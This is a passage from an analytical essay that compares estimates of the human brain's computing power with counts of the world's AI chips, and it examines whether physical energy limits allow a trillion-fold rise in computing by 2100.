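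Kurzweil's estimates rest on similar sums. In 2005 he assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each, and a reset time of five milliseconds, which lets each connection handle up to 200 events a second. That gives about 10¹⁶ events a second. He allowed 1,000 calculations per event to cover what happens in the receiving neuron's branches, which brought his estimate for simulating a brain in detail to 10¹⁹ calculations a second. But 200 events a second is a connection's maximum rate, and by Lennie's energy figures the brain could never supply enough energy to sustain it across all connections. At 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, with the rest of Kurzweil's sum unchanged, the detailed simulation takes only 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ calculations a second.

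Kurzweil's lower figure, 10¹⁶ for reproducing what the brain's regions do, had other support. One simulation of how people locate sounds implied about 10¹⁴ for the whole brain, according to Carlsmith. Another, of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum (a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement), implied 10¹⁵. In a 2012 book, Kurzweil estimated 10¹⁴ by dividing the cortex into small "pattern recognisers" and allowing each one 300,000 calculations a second. Using his 10¹⁴ instead of his 10¹⁶ makes the same machine count as a hundred times more powerful relative to a brain.

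The estimates based on synapses agree fairly well, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because most of them share a method. Carlsmith collected about ten, from 10¹² to 10¹⁷, and nearly all multiply a number of synapses by a firing rate, differing mainly in the numbers they use. If a spike at a synapse is the wrong thing to count, every estimate that uses this method is wrong.

### Could one neuron be a whole network?

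The strongest evidence for a much higher figure comes from work on *dendrites*, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its signals. Dendrites can combine signals in complicated ways and even produce their own spikes, whereas simple models treat them as wires that carry signals to the cell body.

In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues tested how large an artificial neural network must be to imitate a single neuron. They fed random signals to a detailed computer simulation of one type of neuron from the cortex and trained networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. Small networks failed, but one with seven layers of 128 channels each accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the simulated neuron's voltage. Carlsmith calculates that this network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Multiplying that by 10¹¹ neurons gives 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain, 200,000 times Kurzweil's usual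 figure.

When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the effect of the synapses' NMDA receptors from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough to imitate it. So these receptors made the neuron hard to imitate, and the rest of the simulation's biological detail made little difference.

Carlsmith doesn't trust the estimate we get by multiplying the network's computation by 10¹¹, mainly because Beniaguev and colleagues showed only that a network of this size is sufficient. They thought a smaller one might be found. Their network also had to predict the exact timing of spikes, and the brain may not depend on timing that precise. And it can take a big computer to predict something that computes very little. Carlsmith's example is a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to forecast but couldn't do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a better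 test: teach a single living neuron a task that their network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. If the neuron learned it, the high estimates would look much more plausible.

Another argument, which Carlsmith credits to Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and now head of the AI company Anthropic, uses the shape of the neuron to suggest that dendrites can't add very much computation. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs, adding them up takes 1,000 operations and deciding whether to fire takes perhaps 10 more, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs are split among ten branches, each of which adds up its own hundred and then makes a small decision, the total rises only to 1,120. Since the branches form a tree, there can't be more branching points than inputs, and on these assumptions the total can't rise more than about elevenfold. Dendrites could therefore make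 a neuron's processing much more sophisticated without adding much to the number of operations. The argument's weak point is that it counts every input at every time step. Carlsmith counts synapses only when spikes arrive, and against that lower baseline, a few hundred branches updated every millisecond could raise the total a few hundred times.

The method can also give estimates that are far too high. Suppose someone who knew nothing about computers applied it to an Nvidia V100, an AI chip from 2017 with about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks 10⁹ times a second. Counting one operation per transistor per tick, they would estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The chip actually performs about 10¹⁴, which is 200,000 times fewer, because a single multiplication takes many transistors. Counting synapses could overestimate the brain's computation in the same way. Recordings suggest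 that about ten independent variables can often describe the activity of several thousand neighbouring neurons, so a model of the group might need far less computation than a model of each cell.

Neuroscientists can't yet tell which mistake is more likely. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of conditions, and a lack of computing power wasn't the main obstacle.

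### Scaling up from the eye

The second method avoids these questions by starting from what a piece of the brain does. The roboticist Hans Moravec applied it to the retina in 1988. About a million nerve fibres carry the retina's output to the brain. Moravec took the retina's job to be detecting edges and motion. In his experience with robot vision, each detection took about 100 calculations, and he assumed ten detections a second for each fibre, which gives 10⁶ × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ calculations a second. The brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina. Moravec rounded this up to 100,000 and estimated 10¹⁴ calculations a second for the brain.

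Biologists now know that the retina does more than Moravec assumed. For example, it anticipates the path of a moving object and responds when an expected flash fails to appear. Newer estimates use neural networks trained to predict the spikes in retinal fibres when the eye sees natural images. Carlsmith estimates that two such networks need 10⁷ and 10⁸ FLOP/s per fibre, compared with Moravec's 1,000 calculations per second. That implies 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone.

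A few overlooked functions can't explain a gap of four or five orders of magnitude. Part of it probably arises because Moravec estimated the computation needed to do the retina's task, while the networks have to reproduce its exact output. The networks may also be larger than necessary, since their designers wanted accuracy and had little reason to keep them small.

Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain adds more uncertainty. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Moravec preferred to scale by mass and volume, arguing that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg, who has written about brain simulation, objected that the tissues are too different to compare by volume, and preferred to count neurons. Across these scaling methods, Moravec's estimate for the retina implies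 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain, and the estimates based on neural-network models of the retina imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰.

Carlsmith also based an estimate on the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. Image-recognition networks do something similar to part of its work, and they detect features like those its neurons respond to. A shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), gives the calculation. The network EfficientNet-B2 sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as a person and needs 10⁹ operations per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their pace takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

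Human vision is better than the network's in several ways, and Carlsmith guesses in his middle case that matching it fully would take 100 times as much computing, or 10¹² FLOP/s. He also guesses that this kind of recognition occupies 1% of the visual cortex, which holds 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons. The task would then use between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the brain, which puts the whole brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Other guesses give anything from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. He calls his inputs "very made-up". Still, to get an answer well above 10¹⁷, he would have had to assume that the network does about a thousandth of the work of 1% of the *primary* visual cortex, which is only the first stage of the visual cortex. He takes this as weak evidence that his range isn't far too low.

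### Limits from energy and communication

The brain runs on about 20 watts. Physics sets a minimum, called the Landauer limit, on the heat a computer gives off each time it erases a bit. On 20 watts, an ideal computer could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each operation erased one bit, it could also perform at most that many operations a second. The maximum falls to about 10²¹ for operations on 8-bit numbers, and to about 10¹⁹ if the computer multiplies the way present-day chips do.

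Merkle's 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules for moving an impulse one millimetre is nearly two million times the minimum for erasing a bit. That real neurons use so much more energy than the minimum is one reason to expect the true requirement to be well below the limit. But the requirement could exceed the limit, because a computer can in theory do long calculations while erasing very few bits, and nobody has shown that the brain doesn't somehow do the same. Carlsmith thinks the requirement is unlikely to exceed these figures, though partly because several physicists and computer scientists told him so with some confidence.

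The fourth method estimates how much the brain computes from how quickly it moves information around. It assumes that the brain balances communication and arithmetic much as a well-designed computer does, so that processors aren't left waiting for data. AI Impacts compared the rate at which spikes cross synapses with a standard measure of how fast supercomputers follow links in a network, and put the brain at 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ links a second. Eight leading supercomputers performed roughly 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every link per second, and at that ratio the brain would perform between 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The computer scientist Paul Christiano made a rougher comparison with a single V100 chip and thought that the brain communicated no better than the chip, which suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least a hundred, and Carlsmith checked neither of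 them. The brain may also be balanced quite differently from a computer, because it evolved with a limited energy supply and slow parts that took few resources to make.

Communication between the brain and the outside world is far slower. The neuroscientist Markus Meister told Carlsmith that people's movements carry only about 10 to 40 bits a second. Meister and Jieyu Zheng have since argued that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, whether a person is typing, speaking or solving a puzzle. For example, a fast typist produces about ten characters a second, and English text carries about one bit per character because readers can mostly guess what comes next. Their figure includes the choices a person makes but not the constant muscle adjustments that keep the typist upright.

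A slow output can take a lot of computing to produce, as an example from Carlsmith shows. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give RSA-240, a number about 800 bits long, took the equivalent of 900 years on one processor core, even though the question and the answer would each fit into a text message. The figure of 10 bits a second is therefore good evidence about how fast people act, but it doesn't limit how much computing goes into each act.

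### What the estimates do to the ratio

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match a human brain, given the right software. He sees an under 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is necessary. These are his personal odds, and he admits that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain simulation, attendees chose levels of detail that would require between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s, but they weren't a random sample either.

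The table shows how many human brains a machine performing 10²⁸ operations a second equals under each estimate. By Kurzweil's usual estimate, it equals a trillion.

| Estimate | Operations per second for one brain | Brains in a machine of 10²⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, retina | 10¹⁴ | 100 trillion |
| Merkle, three methods | 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ | 1 trillion to 1,000 trillion |
| Kurzweil, reproducing the brain's regions | 10¹⁶ | 1 trillion |
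| Kurzweil, detailed simulation | 10¹⁹ | 1 billion |
| Carlsmith, modelling the cells | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 100 billion to 1,000 trillion |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 10 trillion |
| Neural-network models of the retina, scaled up | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ | 100 million to 1 trillion |
| Beniaguev's network for every neuron | 2 × 10²¹ | 5 million |

The spread in these estimates matters less for a forecast to 2100 than for one to 2045. At the pace Epoch AI measured, nearly six years for each factor of ten, going from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ takes about 23 years, and going on to 10²¹ takes another 23. A delay that long is enough to ruin a prediction for 2045, but it wouldn't affect a forecast of a trillion-fold rise measured from today's machines, which doesn't depend on an estimate of the brain.

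On Carlsmith's central estimate, one Nvidia H100, at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, already has enough raw speed for a human mind. He had warned that this speed wouldn't make such a mind available, because somebody has to create the software and training a system takes far more computing than running it. Memory may also limit a chip long before its arithmetic speed does.

### Bricks and steel

Carlsmith argues that the question "how many FLOP/s is the brain equivalent to?" has no definite answer until someone says what they mean by it. Kurzweil speaks of machines that match the brain's computing power, as if the brain had a rating in operations per second that we don't know very well.

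He compares it to planning a brick bridge over a river when the only existing bridge is made of steel. You might work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough to do the job of all that steel, which would be useful to know. But a better design might need far fewer, and you can't learn how many fewer by studying the steel bridge. If somebody then asks how many bricks the steel bridge is *equivalent* to, there is nothing further to find out, because no particular number of bricks corresponds to it.

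People who ask for the brain's equivalent in FLOP/s could mean at least four things:

- They could mean the fewest FLOP/s that would do everything the brain does, by any method at all. This is a clear question, but studying the brain can't answer it, because the brain is only one design and perhaps a wasteful one.
- They could mean the fewest that would do it in the brain's own way. Then someone has to decide how similar is similar enough. A copy of every molecule needs perhaps 10⁴³, a copy of every spike far less, and nothing in the brain marks one level as the right one.
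- They could mean the fewest for a system that engineers could realistically find or train. That depends on the engineers as much as on the brain.
- Or they could have in mind the way we rate an ordinary computer. But we rate a V100 by the multiplications it was built to do, and nobody built the brain to do multiplications.

Christiano suspected that, for some tasks, the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and also use most of its resources. If he is right, estimates based on the brain would be close to the minimum computation those tasks require, which would provide an answer under the first meaning. Carlsmith didn't investigate the claim.

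I think the bridge argument is a stronger objection to Kurzweil's ratios than the wide range of estimates is, because better neuroscience might narrow the range, but no experiment can settle which of the four meanings to use. Even so, if 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough for one human mind, a machine with 10²⁸ FLOP/s could run *at least* ten trillion of them, given the software and memory. This doesn't imply that any of those minds would be more intelligent than a person.

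### Do brains with more parts think better?

Comparing brains is a rough way to check whether computing power measures intelligence, because brains differ in how many neurons and synapses they have. If more of these meant proportionally more intelligence, the differences in intelligence should be observable.

The total number of neurons is a poor guide to differences in intelligence between species. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a neuroscientist who counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue and counting the nuclei, found with colleagues that an African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human. Nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, and the elephant's cortex has only about 5.6 billion, compared with 16 billion in the human cortex. She therefore regards the number of neurons in the cortex as the better measure. If she is right, as she may well be, where the neurons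 are and how they connect matters more than the total, yet every estimate in this section that starts from 10¹¹ neurons uses the total.

The human cerebellum raises the same problem. It holds about 69 billion neurons, or 80% of the brain's total, in about a tenth of the brain's mass. A very small number of people have no cerebellum. According to some reports, a few of them have only mild difficulties with thinking, but other researchers dispute this, and many such people are seriously impaired. Carlsmith doesn't cut his estimate by 80% to reflect these cases, since delicate skills such as surgery probably need the cerebellum. Surgeons also sometimes remove or disconnect half of a patient's brain to stop severe epilepsy. In one study, IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of 53 patients. These patients' brains were already damaged, and the half they lost may have contributed little, so the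 result doesn't show that half of a healthy brain is unnecessary.

Brain size varies by as much as a factor of two among healthy adults. People with larger brains score slightly better on intelligence tests, with a correlation of about 0.24 in a 2015 meta-analysis by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues. This means that about 6% of the variation in test scores (the square of 0.24) goes along with variation in brain volume. A person whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average scores about 3.6 IQ points higher on average. Volume is a crude stand-in for the number of synapses, and a twofold range can't show what a millionfold one would do. Still, among human brains, which share much the same design, more hardware has come with only a small gain in measured intelligence.

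## Counts of the computing power installed worldwide

Two groups of researchers have counted the world's computing machines, a necessary step in comparing them with brains. Martin Hilbert, a social scientist, and Priscila López, an information scientist, covered everything from pocket calculators to supercomputers for the years 1986 to 2007. Epoch AI counts only chips made for AI, and its figures begin in 2022.

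### All kinds of computers, 1986 to 2007

Hilbert and López tracked 60 technologies that store, send or process information, including books and vinyl records. For computing, they used about 300 sources, such as the TOP500 list of supercomputers and published speed tests of personal computers. They measured computing power in *instructions* per second. An instruction is one step of a program, such as an addition or a comparison.

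In a 2011 paper in *Science*, quoted at length in History of Information's *Hilbert & López Study*, Hilbert and López estimated that the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second in 2007, and that this capacity had grown by 58% a year. "General-purpose" means that the user decides what the machine does, so the figure includes phones and game consoles as well as personal computers and servers. Hilbert and López described it as "in the same ballpark area" as the maximum number of nerve impulses one human brain can produce per second, which they put at 10¹⁷.

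The ballpark is a large one, since 6.4 × 10¹⁸ is 64 times 10¹⁷. They also compared the computers with a brain working flat out. Carlsmith's later estimate of the average is only 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses each second, and on that basis the computers of 2007 matched somewhere between 6,400 and 640,000 brains. (This still treats one instruction as the equal of one nerve impulse, for which there is no particular justification.)

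*How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (Hilbert and López, 2012) added three kinds of specialised chip to the count: signal processors, the microcontrollers inside cars and microwave ovens, and GPUs, which were then used mainly for graphics. With these included, the total rose about 270,000-fold, from 7.3 × 10¹⁴ instructions per second in 1986 to 1.96 × 10²⁰ in 2007. General-purpose machines made up 41% of the total in 1986 and 3% in 2007, and specialised chips made up the rest. The update also slightly revised the growth rates, to 61% a year for general-purpose machines and 86% for specialised chips.

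Growth in the total sped up, averaging about 63% a year from 1986 to 1993, 87% from 1993 to 2000, and 95% from 2000 to 2007. Part of this acceleration, which resembles Kurzweil's double exponential, comes from a change in the mix of devices. GPUs overtook microcontrollers as the largest source of computing power after the mid-1990s. As a fast-growing source makes up more of the total, the total grows faster, even if no source's own growth rate rises.

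### How Epoch AI counts AI chips

Chip makers seldom publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue. Its *Methodology* describes the calculation for Nvidia, the largest seller. Epoch AI takes the revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter from AI computing, splits it among chip models using the company's comments to investors, and divides each model's share by an estimated average price. For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 541,000 chips of one model, the B300, based on $23 billion of sales at $43,000 each.

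Epoch then converts every chip into *H100-equivalents* by dividing its peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100. A B300 counts as about 2.5, so those 541,000 chips add 1.37 million H100-equivalents.

Figures from Nvidia provide one good check on Epoch's method. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped four million chips of the H100's generation and three million of the next outside China. Epoch's method gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which are about 8% too high and 15% too low. Epoch's figures for other companies are weaker. It estimates Google's chips from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and Huawei's from the guesses of outside analysts, and it is least confident about Amazon's. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of a typical 90% confidence interval is about twice the bottom.

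In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave the first worldwide total, more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The chips alone draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average power use of New York City. The servers and buildings around them roughly double that draw.

Four months later, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the total for chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. The January figure differs mostly because its Nvidia data stopped in late October and so missed most of the fourth quarter. Epoch also estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, so buyers acquired roughly 13 million H100-equivalents that year. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times as large, which would match the growth Epoch has measured since 2024, the total will be around 53 million by the end of the year.

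### Converting chips into brains

An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Fifteen million of them therefore perform 3 × 10²², and 20 million perform 4 × 10²². Dividing by the estimates of what one brain computes gives the number of *brain-equivalents*:

| Assumed operations per second for one brain | 15 million H100-equivalents (January 2026 count) | 20 million (sold by end of 2025) | 53 million (projected, end of 2026) |
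|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 3 billion | 4 billion | 11 billion |
| 10¹⁵ | 30 million | 40 million | 110 million |
| 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil's usual figure) | 3 million | 4 million | 11 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 300,000 | 400,000 | 1.1 million |
| 10²¹ | 30 | 40 | 110 |

If the lowest estimate of the human brain's computing power is right, AI chips will have overtaken the combined brains of everyone alive by the end of 2026. If the highest is right, the entire AI industry has only as much computing power as the combined brains of a small village. Epoch's chip counts may be off by 50% or so, but that error is tiny compared with this range, so better counts would barely narrow it.

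These totals also add up machines that are not working together. According to Epoch AI, the largest data centre in June 2025 had about 300,000 H100-equivalents. That is the computing power of about 600,000 brains, if each brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second.

### Peak speed and useful work

The brain-equivalents in the table are too high in one respect, because they compare the top speed of every chip ever sold with estimates of the brain's computing power that are mostly based on its average activity.

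Chips take time to install, and Epoch estimates that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025. The total also includes any chips that owners have retired, though this matters little while most chips are new. Chips in operation run below the speeds on their specification sheets, often because data doesn't reach them fast enough.

How close AI chips get to their peak speed depends partly on *memory bandwidth*, the rate at which a chip can read from its memory. The world's AI chips could together read 70 million terabytes per second by March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Dividing their combined peak of 4 × 10²² operations per second by 7 × 10¹⁹ bytes per second gives about 570, the number of operations a chip has to do for each byte it reads to reach full speed. A language model writing a reply to one person uses each of its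 stored numbers for only about two operations per word or piece of a word. At one byte per number, that is less than 1% of peak speed. AI companies get much closer to the peak by serving many users at once, because the chip can then use each number it reads for all of them.

Many of the chips are also not used for the most advanced AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used in December 2025, from 1.74 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI down to 615,000 at SpaceXAI. Together they used about 6.1 million, which is 38% of the computing power in operation on the higher count and about half on the lower one. The rest went to other work, such as running smaller companies' models, generating video, and choosing which posts and advertisements people see on Instagram, but a chip doing this work still counts as two human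 brains at 10¹⁵.

If 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation, they averaged a third of their peak speed (an illustrative figure), and only the leading developers' share counted, the 40 million brains in the table would fall to about four million. That tenfold reduction is a large correction to an estimate of today's computing power, but at recent growth rates the industry would offset it in two and a half years.

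Memory is a much tighter limit than speed, at least for a machine that works the way a brain does. A brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, and storing the strength of each one in a single byte would take 100,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing one brain's synapses would take 1,250 H100s, even though a single H100 is fast enough to run two brains at 10¹⁵ operations per second each. Twenty million H100s are fast enough for 40 million brains but could hold only about 16,000 different ones. They could run many more copies, since copies of one mind can share the same stored strengths as long as they don't learn different things. A system that did a brain's work by some other method might need far less memory.

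The choice of 8-bit numbers matters less. If a brain needed 16-bit numbers, every entry in the table would be half as large. The choice barely affects growth rates, because chips that are faster at one precision are usually faster at the others by a similar factor.

Peak speed can also understate progress. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for *agentic inference*, or running AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power, based on specification sheets, had grown 2.6-fold.

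### Phones, games consoles and ordinary servers

Epoch leaves out nearly everything Hilbert and López counted, including phones, personal computers, ordinary servers and gaming GPUs. If general-purpose computing had kept growing by 58% a year after 2007, it would have reached about 2.4 × 10²² instructions per second by 2025, more than half of the AI chips' 4 × 10²².

The earlier growth rate of general-purpose computing almost certainly didn't last until 2025. A fast 16-core processor that runs at five billion cycles per second and completes four instructions per cycle on each core manages about 3 × 10¹¹ instructions per second. Reaching 2.4 × 10²² instructions per second would take about nine such processors for every person on Earth. The 86% growth of specialised chips can't have lasted either. It would have produced more than 10²⁵ instructions per second by 2025, equivalent to nearly one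 H100 per person if an instruction counts as one operation. Both rates were averages over 21 years, and they must have fallen well before the next 18 years were over.

AI chips therefore probably hold a larger share of the world's computing power than those extrapolations suggest, though gaming GPUs could still add a good deal to the total. The two inventories also can't be joined into one series, because the first covers almost everything except the chips that now matter most to AI, few of which existed in 2007, and the second covers only those chips.

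### How long a trillion-fold rise would take

In January 2026 Epoch estimated that AI computing power had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. It fitted the trend to the computing power sold each quarter rather than the total stock, but the two grow at the same rate if growth is steady.

Growth has not been steady. By November 2026, Epoch AI had put it at roughly sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT set off a rush to buy H100s, and about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The rate may have fallen further since then, but the evidence is not statistically significant and might only reflect a lull before Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, appears in the sales figures. For Nvidia alone, Epoch AI found an even lower rate of about 2.3-fold a year since 2019.

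At 2.5-fold a year, a trillion-fold rise takes 12 ÷ log₁₀(2.5) = 12 ÷ 0.398, or about 30 years.

| What grew | Period | Growth per year | Years for a trillion-fold rise | Date, starting from the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computers | 1986–2007 | 58% | 60 | 2086 |
| Specialised chips | 1986–2007 | 86% | 45 | 2070 |
| Nvidia AI chips | since 2019 | 2.3-fold | 33 | 2059 |
| AI chips sold per quarter | 2022–2025 | 3.3-fold | 23 | 2049 |
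| AI chips sold per quarter | since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 30 | 2056 |

Each of these rates exceeds the 45% a year needed for a trillion-fold rise by 2100, and would produce that rise at least 14 years early. But nobody has observed any of them for longer than 21 years, and the two that can be followed beyond their original period didn't last.

Individual companies have grown even faster. OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, a pace that would produce a trillion-fold rise in about 20 years. OpenAI can't keep up that pace for nearly that long, because it has been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. In an example from Epoch, two companies together start with a fifth of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. Within five years, they would be using about 80% of the total.

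Matching a trillion human brains would take much less growth than multiplying today's computing power by a trillion. If matching one brain takes 10¹⁵ operations per second, matching a trillion takes 10²⁷, which is 25,000 times the capacity of the chips sold by the end of 2025. Computing power growing 2.5-fold a year would reach that level in about 11 years, or in about 26 if matching a brain takes 10²¹. At the same growth rate, and at 10¹⁵ per brain, it would match the combined brains of eight billion people in less than six years, in late 2031. That is close to the date Musk gave at Davos for AI smarter than all of humanity, if he meant computing power.

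Kurzweil forecast that by the early 2030s, each year's new machines would add as much computing power as all of humanity has (10²⁶ calculations per second). This forecast also looks more accurate on this measure than it did on price. AI chips sold in 2025 added about 2.7 × 10²² calculations per second, and if that amount grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach 10²⁶ in 2034.

This is because buyers have been spending more to make up for the chips' poorer value. Epoch's estimate that price-performance improves by 49% a year explains a factor of about 1.5 in the yearly growth factor of 2.5. Spending explains the other factor of 1.7, which matches the 70% a year by which the largest data-centre owners have been raising their investment. If prices kept improving at the same rate, reaching Kurzweil's 10²⁶ in 2034 would require yearly spending on chips alone to rise from $196 billion in 2025 to about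 $21 trillion. That is close to a fifth of what the world economy now produces and about twenty times what he had allowed for.

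## Whether the growth could last until 2100

At recent growth rates, AI chips would complete a trillion-fold rise in the 2050s. Whether those rates can continue depends partly on physical limits to how much computing a planet can power and cool. Growth could speed up if AI systems take over more of the work of improving AI, though economists and philosophers disagree about whether it would.

### The power that a trillion-fold rise would need

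The 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted in January 2026 drew about 10 gigawatts (10¹⁰ watts) for the chips alone. A trillion times as much computing at the same efficiency would draw 10²² watts. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, so the computers would need nearly 60,000 times as much power as the whole planet gets from the Sun. They would also turn all of it into heat. To radiate 10²² watts into space, the Earth's surface would have to glow at about 4,300 K, or three-quarters of the temperature of the Sun's surface. (K stands for kelvins, which are degrees above absolute zero.)

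Most of the rise would therefore have to come from chips that do more with each joule of energy. If AI used 1% of the sunlight, it would draw 1.7 × 10¹⁵ watts, which is roughly 85 times all the energy people use today and 170,000 times the power AI used in January 2026. Chips would still have to become about six million times more efficient. The chips of January 2026 used 3.3 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each operation on 8-bit numbers (10¹⁰ watts divided by 3 × 10²² operations per second), and those of 2100 would have to use about 6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules.

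Efficiency and power use both seem to be growing fast enough for a trillion-fold increase by 2100. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten, which implies that efficiency doubles about every 23 months. At that pace, a six-million-fold gain in efficiency would take about 44 years. Power use has been growing faster than it needs to. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that data centres' power requirements have roughly doubled every year, and that American AI data centres could draw 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade, not far below the 120 gigawatts that all of American industry averaged in 2025. If AI's power use kept doubling every year, it would reach 1% of the Earth's sunlight in about 2043, which is a reason to expect the doubling to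 stop.

### The least energy that an operation can use

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum energy cost of erasing a bit. Erasing means setting the bit to 0 whatever it was before, so two different pasts lead to the same present. At the level of particles, physics doesn't allow this, because each state of a closed system comes from exactly one earlier state. The bit's old value therefore has to go somewhere, as the physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains. If it doesn't go into another part of the computer's memory, it goes into the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The least heat per bit, the Landauer limit, is

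E = k_B T ln 2

where T is the temperature in kelvins and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K, about room temperature, the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The 6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules allowed for each operation is 20 times this limit. That margin might be enough if an operation erased a single bit, but an ordinary multiplication erases many. A chip multiplies by sending bits through *logic gates*, small circuits that each apply one simple rule. An AND gate takes in two bits and outputs a 1 only if both are 1. When it outputs a 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs, and once the chip overwrites them, nothing in its memory shows which pair it was.

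*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how many times transistors switch during a multiplication. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers has 16 AND gates and 12 small adding circuits, about 300 transistors in all. Typically about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch at each step, so one multiplication takes at least 30 switching events. Multiplying 8-bit numbers the same way takes about four times as many, because every digit of one number has to be multiplied by every digit of the other. If each of those 120 events erased just one bit at the Landauer limit, the multiplication would use six times the energy allowed.

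Real switches can't work at the limit either. If a transistor used so little energy to hold a bit, the surrounding heat would keep flipping it at random. Ho and colleagues expect reliable storage to take 10 to 100 times more energy. The most efficient switch they consider possible would use 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, so the energy allowed for a whole multiplication would be enough for two switches.

### How much better conventional chips can get

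Nearly all of today's chips use a technology called CMOS. To estimate how energy-efficient CMOS could become, Ho and colleagues added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them. Charging the wires takes a large share of the energy, and the amount of charge that a given length of wire holds at a given voltage has barely changed in fifteen years. Engineers can reduce this energy by shrinking transistors, which shortens the wires, or by lowering the voltage, which is now about 0.7 volts. In theory a transistor can switch at 0.036 volts, but Ho and colleagues doubt that complex circuits would be reliable at that voltage and assume a minimum of 0.1 volts.

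They gave each quantity a range and drew values at random from all the ranges together. The central result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers. After adjusting for precision, this is 207 times better than an H100 running 16-bit numbers. For the 8-bit numbers in the energy example, the same ceiling is about 400 times better, because the H100 gains less from shorter numbers than an ideal chip would. The uncertainty is about a factor of five either way. The energy example needs a six-million-fold gain, but even with every quantity at its most favourable value, the gain would be under 100,000-fold. The ranges are partly guesses, but they would have to be badly wrong for the example to be feasible.

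With a 400-fold gain in efficiency and 1% of the Earth's sunlight, AI's computing power could rise about 70 million-fold from its January 2026 level, which is nearly eight of the twelve orders of magnitude in a trillion-fold rise. It would reach that limit around 2045 if it kept growing at the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year. If it grew at 45% a year, the rate needed for a trillion-fold rise by 2100, it would reach the limit in the 2070s, about 25 years too early.

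The same ceiling rules out Kurzweil's argument for 2045, at least with conventional chips. He expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s. If a calculation is an 8-bit operation, that machine would draw about 85 gigawatts even at the central estimate of the efficiency limit. He also expected the computing added each year to equal a billion times that of all humanity, or 10³⁵ calculations per second. Running it would take 500 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

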